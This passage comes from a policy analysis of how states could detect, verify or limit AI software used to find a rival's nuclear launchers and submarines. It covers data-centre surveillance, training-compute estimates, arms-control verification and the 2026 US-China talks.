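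The analyst would need 12 independent signs as weak as the surge to raise the probability from 5% to above 50%. In practice the signs aren't independent, because a national AI boom produces more data centres, better models, more papers and more military contracts at the same time, so these four signs are mostly evidence of the same boom.

An analyst would learn more from the absence of a surge than from its presence, since the absence would lower the probability of a disarming programme from 5% to about 1.7%. But this holds only if such a programme would cause a surge 90% of the time, which depends on how much computing power it needs.

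The result also depends heavily on the starting figure. An analyst who started at 20% would reach 71% after seeing the stronger sign. Two governments with different starting figures could therefore see the same evidence and disagree about whether to act on it.

### What satellites show about data centres

The best public record of AI infrastructure comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the largest in November 2026 as a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for Anthropic, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing hardware. It was followed by Colossus 2 in Memphis, at about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on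 average.

Such an estimate falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Colossus 2 could plausibly be anywhere from about 680 to 1,320 megawatts, so it may not rank behind New Carlisle.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory: cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. The number and size of the fans on the cooling units indicate how much heat the units can remove, and so roughly how much power the chips draw.

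Satellite images can also show whether a site is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) tracks a Chinese campus in Inner Mongolia. Signs that a building there has started operating include water vapour above the cooling towers, cars parked outside, and the coloured smears that moving fan blades leave in the images. By this method, the campus grew from the equivalent of 19,000 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip that analysts use as a unit of computing capacity) in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026. That is only about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

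Tracking one large site is much easier than estimating a country's total computing capacity. Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk, put China's supply at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The difference between the low and high estimates equals the capacity of 37 Horinger campuses. Part of the supply is computing that Chinese users access remotely through cloud services, which may not be visible to satellites over China.

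Other records can fill some of the gaps. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests tracking key components through customs data and looking for unusual electricity use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds suppliers' documents, since a data centre needs many specialised parts besides its chips.

These records don't show what the computers are doing. Satellites probably can't even distinguish AI data centres from other kinds, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a single cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

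Civilian demand explains most of the growth. Since mid-2024 the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI, and the companies at the top of the ranking sell chatbots and cloud services to the public. American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networks reached 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, up from 0.7%. The 70% chance of a surge without a programme is therefore too low for the United States or China today. The figure is probably close to 100%, which would make a surge almost no evidence of a programme.

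### How small a site could be

A disarming programme might not need a large data centre. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, and much less reliably below that. A 10-megawatt site needs large cooling towers, which look odd on a building that covers only about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioners.

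The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single open study, in which an automatic classifier found every site above it and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

Published training figures show what sites this small could do. Meta's Llama 3 405B, a large language model from 2024, trained on 16,384 H100 chips for 54 days, according to Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* That is about 21 million GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour.

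Image and sonar models need far less compute. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a general image model with a version for satellite pictures. A single training run of its largest version took 61,440 GPU-hours, and the whole project, including experiments, took about 9 million. *SatMAE* (2022), an earlier satellite-image model, took 960 hours to train on older chips. In *The Computation of Generalized Embeddings for Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (2025), Hummel, Gansekoele and colleagues trained models to recognise ships and marine mammals from hydrophone recordings, each in ten hours or less on a single chip.

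The last column of the table assumes that the work divides evenly among 100 H100s, the number that fits in a container.

| Training job | GPU-hours | Time on 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | about 21 million | 24 years |
| DINOv3, whole project | about 9 million | 10 years |
| DINOv3, one run of the largest version | 61,440 | 26 days |
| SatMAE | 960, on older chips | under 10 hours |
| Sonar model of Hummel and colleagues | at most 10, on an older chip | minutes |

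A state could therefore train a model as large as DINOv3 in a container in under a month. It could repeat the entire DINOv3 project in about a year on 1,000 H100s, at a site that would probably still go unnoticed in satellite images.

Finding a quiet submarine is much harder than telling a tanker from a tug, so a navy would probably use more computing power than Hummel and colleagues did. But a thousand times as much would still take only about four days in the container. The navy would also still need recordings of the right targets. *SARATR-X-v2* (2026), a model for recognising objects in radar images, was trained on just eight chips but used 17 collections of images.

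Running a detector takes computing power too. The Missouri researchers' network scored about 19.6 million squares to search 88,640 square kilometres of China. At the same density, the whole country would come to about 2.1 billion squares. If one chip scored, say, 1,000 squares a second, searching them all in ten minutes would take about 3,500 chips, or 3.5 megawatts. Using smaller squares to find single launchers could push this above 10 megawatts, but a site that size would be one of several hundred around the world. The computers would also be idle most of the time, until new images arrived.

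A military can also start from a model that a company has already trained. *Mind the Gap* (2024) describes militaries working with AI companies to adapt commercial models to military data, and argues that rules triggered by large amounts of training compute overlook this. The large training run is then a civilian one, and the military itself could use very little compute.

In contrast, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) hypothesizes that compute tracks specific risks more closely in military AI than in general AI. The training figures are evidence against this for detection models, but it could still be true of military systems that depend on very large models, such as those that plan operations or write software.

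### More capability from the same chips

Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result. Suppose the requirement halves every year. A job that needs 10,000 chips today would need 1,250 in three years, which could fit in a site too small for satellites to find reliably. After seven years it would need about 78, few enough to fit in a container. A rival that kept the same chips could do eight times as much useful work after three years, but an analyst counting data centres would report no change.

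Analysts may also miss gains that involve no training run. Daley notes that some models can solve harder problems if they use more computing power on each answer. He calls training compute a "feasible warning indicator, not capability itself".

Testing public models avoids this problem, since anyone can do it. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and published a comparison with American ones. Pimpale puts the overall American lead over China at about seven months.

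Public tests cover only the models that developers choose to release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so outsiders could not test its best model for about seven months, which is as long as the whole lead Pimpale estimates. A government with a strong model for military use would have no reason to release it.

Pimpale suspects that the leading companies have similar models largely because researchers change employers and take secrets with them. He can imagine this changing if governments start treating those secrets as a matter of national security, and he thinks one country will probably take a lead eventually. That country's public models might not show how large its lead is.

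AI tests are also a poor warning sign because they measure skills such as programming and mathematics. Good results on them don't show that a country has the labelled images or sonar recordings needed to find another country's weapons.

### Contracts and papers

Spending is a more specific sign, because a contract often describes the problem the buyer wants to solve. Total defence budgets show less. In mid-2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The value of such contracts shows that a military wants to use AI, but not whether it wants it for paperwork or for targeting.

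Analysts of the Chinese military read individual procurement notices. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology searched tens of thousands of these notices from 2020 and found several hundred for AI equipment. The notices can show which units are buying what, and a cluster of orders for the same task is a better warning sign than a rising budget. But the most sensitive purchases don't appear in public notices, and a naval laboratory that writes its own software may not need a contractor. Even in the United States, outsiders knew of Project Maven for years without knowing where its software was running.

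Research papers show what a country's scientists can do. China's National University of Defense Technology, for example, openly published the ATRNet-STAR radar images of vehicles, and SARATR-X-v2 was trained on them. But armies also need to recognise vehicles in ordinary wars, so such papers would appear whether or not China wanted to find nuclear launchers. Anyone can also read them, so a method published in China may be used in an American system.

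A halt in publication is sometimes the better clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. He was right, but the inference worked because fission had been an active subject and several leading scientists stopped publishing at about the same time. In a field as large as image recognition, a few researchers might stop publishing because they joined a company.

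Intelligence agencies combine these sources with secret ones. Warning analysts traditionally list the steps a rival would have to take, then watch for them. The list helps most when it includes steps the rival would be unlikely to take without a programme, such as a new effort to record every one of its opponent's missile submarines. The Pentagon's annual report to Congress on the Chinese military describes its missiles, submarines and work on AI, but public reports like this include little of the evidence behind their judgements.

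### Why compute is still worth watching

Compute may be a useful sign of how quickly a country could write many pieces of military software, though it is a poor sign of any particular one. Pimpale expects AI to speed up software, electronics, hardware design and basic research, and notes that stronger models tend to improve in many fields at once. A country with a large lead in AI could therefore improve its sonar, image search, missile guidance and cyberattacks together. Training and running the general models behind such a lead takes far more computing power than training a single detector.

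Very large clusters are hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten note that public research has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. They think most of the rest could be traced too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They can't rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, but they think one near the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

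One suggested hiding place is the seabed. Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could train a model on 100,000 H100s there, and concluded that power and cooling would be manageable. Connecting the chips and maintaining them by hand would be much harder, and only a well-resourced state could do it, at great cost and with long delays. During 54 days of Llama 3 training, unexpected interruptions occurred about once every three hours, and technicians often fix such problems by hand. The project would also need pressure vessels from known shipyards and power cables that perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay. Teague and colleagues considered underground sites and disguised factories more likely.

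A state could spread training over many small sites instead of using one large cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports growing success with this approach, which would weaken the case for watching large clusters.

So far, a large cluster is at least hard to conceal, and it should affect how analysts read other evidence. A rival's large lead in general AI proves little by itself, but an analyst might still raise the starting probability of a disarming programme from 5% to 10%. The stronger sign in the earlier example would then raise that probability to about 53% instead of 34%.

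Even a large lead would speed up only part of the work. Pimpale acknowledges that development eventually depends on how fast people can run experiments. The 1999 build of the US Navy's A-RCI sonar software took about 18 months from start to deployment, including roughly seven for development and laboratory evaluation. If AI had done that work instantly, the Navy would still have needed about 11 months for sea trials, installation and the remaining preparations.

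### From a better model to a better search

A stronger model doesn't help find launchers until its owner has collected data, connected the model to sensors and weapons, tested it, and persuaded commanders to use it. How much warning a rival gets depends on these steps.

At the start, collecting and labelling data can be the slowest step. This took months for the ATRNet-STAR dataset, even though the vehicles were civilian ones that the team could drive anywhere. Training a detector on a dataset like this might take days. Training compute is therefore a sign of what is probably the shortest step.

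Integration and testing leave more traces because they involve ships, aircraft and crews. Testing also takes time, though an owner may deploy the software before testing is finished, as the US Navy often did with its sonar.

Upgrading a system already in service can be much quicker than fielding a new one, as with the corrected Patriot software in 1991. Once a military has linked its satellites, sonars and command posts to one software platform, it could replace the platform's AI model without repeating most of the earlier steps. The first version would therefore give outsiders the most warning, and later ones might give almost none.

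Trust is the hardest step to observe, but it may show in behaviour. If patrol aircraft repeatedly fly straight to places where a submarine has been hiding, their crews probably have new information. That would be much stronger evidence than a new data centre, though a spy or a new sensor could also explain it.

Clear evidence would also come late, when the upgrade was already in use. Waiting for it is therefore safer for a state that relies on launchers and has cheap defences ready than for one that would need a new class of submarine.

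## What could states limit or inspect when the capability lies in software?

Outsiders are likely to get weak or late warning of a software upgrade, so a government might ask its rival to accept limits or inspections. States rarely agree to either for any kind of weapon, even though doing so could save both sides money and reduce the risk of war.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the scarcity of agreements to a conflict between transparency and security. Each government needs enough access to know whether the other is cheating, but that access may also reveal things that would help it in a war. An inspector who visits a base to look for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. If the access needed to expose cheating gives away too much, no agreement will suit both sides.

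Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War because Saddam Hussein's government feared the United States would use the access to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore never convinced the world that Iraq had ended its programmes, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on inspections to keep watch on Germany. The most successful arms limits of that period covered only large warships, which governments could monitor through ordinary spying.

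Coe and Vaynman's model gives a condition for a state to keep a promise not to arm. Leaving out the discount for later gains, it is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. In any period, a secret programme costs k and has a chance λ of succeeding. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the weapon than if its rival caught and punished it. On the left-hand side, S is the largest reward the rival can offer for compliance, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an unfinished programme.

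Suppose λ is 10%, G is 100, k is 2 and S is 20. The temptation is then 8, so cheating has to be discovered at least 40% of the time. In the model, everyone learns of a weapon once it is finished, which happens 10% of the time, so τ needs to be only about 33%. A finished software upgrade can stay hidden, and without that discovery τ has to reach about 44%. If the upgrade also costs almost nothing, τ has to reach about 56%. These figures probably overstate the difference, because a hidden upgrade wins no concessions until its owner reveals it, which makes G smaller.

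The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank that criticizes arms control, doubts that hostile governments will limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. If it is right, better verification would change little. The objection is strong when a government plans to disarm its rival and so has no reason to sign an agreement, but weaker when a government is improving its sonar for ordinary reasons and doesn't want its rival to panic.

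### Where software sits on two scales

Coe and Vaynman's theory doesn't specify which technologies are hardest to monitor. Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, proposed two tests for this, which Daley applies to AI. The first is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, since inspectors learn more when it is widely used. The ratings in the last two rows of this table are judgements.

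| Technology | Telling military from civilian use | Breadth of use | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos, since about 1970 | Easy | Narrow | Numerical limits, at first without inspectors |
| Warships | Easy | Broad | Limits between the world wars, without inspectors |
| Nuclear fuel plants | Hard | Narrow | Regular international inspections |
| Satellites that could attack other satellites | Hard | Broad | Nothing, despite three rounds of talks |
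| Large AI clusters | Easy to find, hard to tell what they are for | Broad | Nothing |
| Software that searches sonar or satellite data | Hard | Broad within the armed forces | Nothing |

Limits on a weapon can become easier or harder to verify over time. In 1964 Washington and Moscow failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. By the early 1970s missiles sat in silos and space rockets had grown larger, so the two were easier to tell apart and the Americans could drop their demand for inspectors. Software for finding a rival's nuclear weapons is unlikely to become easier to verify in this way, because an inspector would have to distinguish it from software for ordinary warfare, and the two may be the same program.

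Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, consider a weapon's military value the most important factor in whether states want to limit it. Limits also work better when the rule is clear and few countries have to agree. Only a handful of states could find another's missile submarines, so few would have to agree to limit submarine-finding software. But that software is militarily valuable, and a clear rule is hard to write when a sonar uses the same code to protect its own submarine and hunt others. Scharre and Lamberth think a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, but that limits on specific uses may work.

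### Limits on equipment and tests

Software needs sensors to supply data and warheads to act on the results, and states have experience limiting both. Suppose a rival has 300 silos and 60 mobile launchers, and the attacker has installed the software upgrade from the earlier example. With 720 warheads, the attacker can aim two at every target, and about three launchers survive on average. Under a cap of 660 warheads, it can still aim two at every silo but only one at each launcher, and about eight launchers survive. The cap works however good the software becomes, as long as destroying a target still sometimes takes a second warhead.

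Satellites can count silos and submarine launch tubes, but inspectors have to check how many warheads a missile carries. The United States and Russia accepted such inspections under New START because an inspector learned little beyond the number. Sensors are harder to limit, because farmers, map-makers and insurers also use imaging satellites, and a state can buy pictures from companies it doesn't own. Satellites can't see hydrophones on the seabed.

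Test limits worked under the ABM Treaty when an upgrade needed a live trial, but software that searches recordings doesn't need one. An attacker might still have to test other parts of the system, such as a missile warhead that receives a launcher's new position in flight. Banning such tests would preserve the launcher's chance to drive away, and foreign radars could probably detect a warhead changing course. But states that want to hit moving ships with conventional missiles would resist the ban.

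### Inspecting code and models

Inspectors could examine the software itself, but it may not offer the kind of physical measurement they can often rely on for nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside but which inspectors told apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. The paper argues that AI has no equivalent because methods for working out what a neural network has learned are not yet good enough to convince experts on all sides.

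Inspectors could instead test a model by running it on sample images or recordings. This would show roughly how well it recognises a launcher, but it would also show the inspectors which disguises defeat the software. The owner, in turn, might learn from the samples how the inspecting state's launchers look to a sensor. The inspectors couldn't fully trust a reassuring result, because the owner might have supplied a deliberately weakened version.

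Inspectors could use a cryptographic hash to check whether a submarine still ran the same software as before. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different string. The owner could hand over the hash of its current software without revealing the code. But the hash doesn't show what the software can do, and the crew could install a different version after the visit. If a swap takes an hour and inspectors make one surprise visit a month, they have roughly a one in 700 chance of arriving during the swap.

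Navies constantly patch software to fix faults, so a rule against changing it would stop harmless repairs. An exception for repairs would let states make the upgrades that the rule was meant to prevent.

### Declared and monitored training runs

Daley examines a demanding but plausible agreement in which the United States and China would declare any AI training run that uses more than a set amount of computing and let the other side monitor it. Companies would keep records that are hard to falsify. A joint body would compare the records with lists of chips and could ask for access to a site if something looked wrong. The agreement would aim to reduce surprise and wouldn't cap what either country could build.

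He is cautious about what this could achieve because he considers training compute a warning indicator, not a measure of capability. He also sees a loop that could undermine the agreement. A government that fears spying restricts what the monitors may see. The restrictions leave doubt about compliance, and domestic opponents use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increases the fear of spying. AI makes this worse because a rival could use it to extract secrets from harmless-looking records, including old ones the rival has stored.

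The test-ban talks of 1963 show how much of this is politics. Instruments couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides negotiated over on-site inspections. Moscow offered three a year and Washington wanted seven, though neither number came from the science. The final treaty left out underground tests. Opponents of a full ban also pointed out that a cheater could muffle an explosion in a large cavern. This was a real possibility, but Daley notes that its importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of limits on compute might similarly object that a cheater could split a training run among many small sites.

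Supporters of technical checks have a good reply to part of this. A chip could sign a record of the work it has done, and a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing the information behind it, could then show that a cluster stayed below the threshold. The monitor would receive a yes or no instead of a description of the model. If this works, states could gain more assurance without more exposure, which would weaken the loop considerably.

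Daley accepts that such a proof can bound what it reveals, under stated assumptions. But he argues that a rival might still learn from a series of answers how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially by combining them with data on electricity use and hiring. Researchers recently measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he thinks nobody has shown that the methods would work against a hostile state. He recommends that experts from both sides test them together before negotiating positions harden. A group of scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades, which is far too slow for AI.

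Neither side of this argument offers much against a search program, because the training run would be too small. A threshold set to catch only language models as large as Llama 3 405B would be hundreds of times the compute used for one run of the largest DINOv3 image model. A threshold of 50,000 GPU-hours would catch that run, but it would also cover any company that used 100 chips for three weeks. Signed records cover only the chips in the scheme, and a state could train a search program on a small number of unregistered ones.

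Monitoring training runs is therefore mainly a way to watch for a large general lead in AI. Timing matters even for that purpose. Daley points out that detecting a forbidden run after the owner has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning.

### Transparency and distance

States can also exchange information without accepting limits, through what diplomats call confidence-building measures. A navy could publish its testers' findings, as the Pentagon did for its A-RCI sonar, or announce large submarine-hunting exercises in advance. These steps wouldn't prove that no better program existed, but they would give a worried rival a baseline and some innocent explanations for what it sees.

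Exchanging data about nuclear forces could help an attacker. In the earlier example, an attacker that could find almost every launcher still needed to know how many there were to be sure it had found them all, and a declared total would give it that number. The same total reassures a rival that is counting weapons and helps one that is planning to destroy them, which is the conflict Coe and Vaynman describe. States could reduce the problem by declaring a ceiling instead of an exact count, or by declaring launchers without saying which ones work.

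Rules about behaviour can be agreed without inspecting software. Two nuclear powers could agree, for example, to keep their submarine-hunting ships and aircraft out of each other's missile submarine patrol areas. Such a rule would rely on the fact that no program can find a submarine that its sensors are too far away to hear. The distance would need a generous margin because better software can extend a sonar's range. Assuming practical spreading, a 10 dB processing gain would extend a 30-kilometre detection range to about 140 kilometres, so a 100-kilometre rule would be too short.

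The owner of the submarines could detect surface ships and aircraft that broke the rule, but probably not a quiet attack submarine, which is the most dangerous follower. The owner would also have to disclose where its submarines patrol. If that reduced the search area from 50 million square kilometres to 1 million, an attacker that later ignored the rule would need only a fiftieth as many sensors. Russia and China would reveal less than the United States because their submarines already tend to stay near home, so the United States has less reason to agree.

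American and Chinese officers already discuss behaviour at sea. *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes a November meeting that reviewed the rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. A separate group on crisis communication met in Washington earlier that month. The encounter rules aim to prevent accidents and don't require anyone to stay away.

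### The talks in 2026

There is little sign that states are negotiating any of these limits. The INF Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights, and a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe had already collapsed before New START expired in February, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

The White House said in September that Trump had called for three-way arms-control negotiations with Russia and China, according to EconoTimes' *Trump’s Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026). At the Shenzhen summit, the three leaders pledged a dialogue on nuclear risks, one of four points in their declaration. The text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), also reaffirms that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", but it does not mention AI or inspections.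 Analysts had expected no major agreement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026).

The United States and China have a separate dialogue on AI. In September they agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). According to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet UDN, Bessent and a Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the first round, and officials prepared the second, planned for 27 November, through the two countries' trade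 talks.

This agenda suits commercial models and accidents. It does not cover a satellite-image detector that an intelligence agency never releases, or a sonar program that works as its owner intended. The long-running United Nations talks in Geneva concern autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's approval, so they do not cover software that gives an analyst a list of possible launchers.

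Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that political upheavals, such as a change of leader, can lead rivals to sign agreements. Governments that had relied on informal understandings then choose agreements with light monitoring, while those that had expected to be deceived accept the risk of intensive verification. Washington, Moscow and Beijing mostly expect deception, so by this argument they would want intensive verification, the kind that software makes most costly and least reliable.

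### Steps a state can take alone

Because software can be upgraded overnight, a rule can constrain an upgrade only if it covers something that takes longer to change. States could limit warheads, radars and satellites, though satellites are hard to cap because they also have civilian uses. Rules on distance would partly work, since ships need days to reach a patrol area. Code inspections would not, because the code can change soon after it is inspected, and monitoring training runs helps only with the largest models.

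Without an agreement, a state can still change its own forces. In the earlier example, an attacker that uses one warhead against each of 60 launchers leaves 16 intact before its software upgrade and eight after it. The table lists several ways the defender could respond and gives the average number of surviving launchers from the same illustrative model.

| Defender's response | Average survivors after the upgrade | Time needed |
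|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | None |
| Move more often, which cuts the attacker's tracking success from 97% to 82% | 16 | Days to weeks |
| Double the force to 120 launchers, with the attacker adding 60 warheads | 16 | Years |
| Add 60 convincing decoys, with the attacker limited to 60 warheads | 33 | Months |
| Add 60 convincing decoys, with the attacker free to add warheads | 8 | Months |

Moving launchers more often is the quickest way to undo the upgrade, and the defender can do it without knowing how the software works. But it wears out vehicles and crews and takes launchers out of guarded bases. The last two rows show that decoys depend on the attacker being short of warheads. A warhead cap would therefore make a defender's precautions far more effective, even if the treaty didn't mention software.

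Building a larger force is the most expensive response, and rivals can see it. A government that builds 60 launchers because it fears an algorithm could find its existing ones will look as though it is starting an arms race, especially if the algorithm doesn't exist. The other side may not connect the build-up with its own software, and explaining the reason would mean admitting that the launchers might be easy to find. Dispersing launchers in a crisis can look even worse, because a state preparing to attack would do the same. If a state practises dispersal routinely in peacetime and announces the exercises in advance, its rival has less reason to see a later one as preparation for war.
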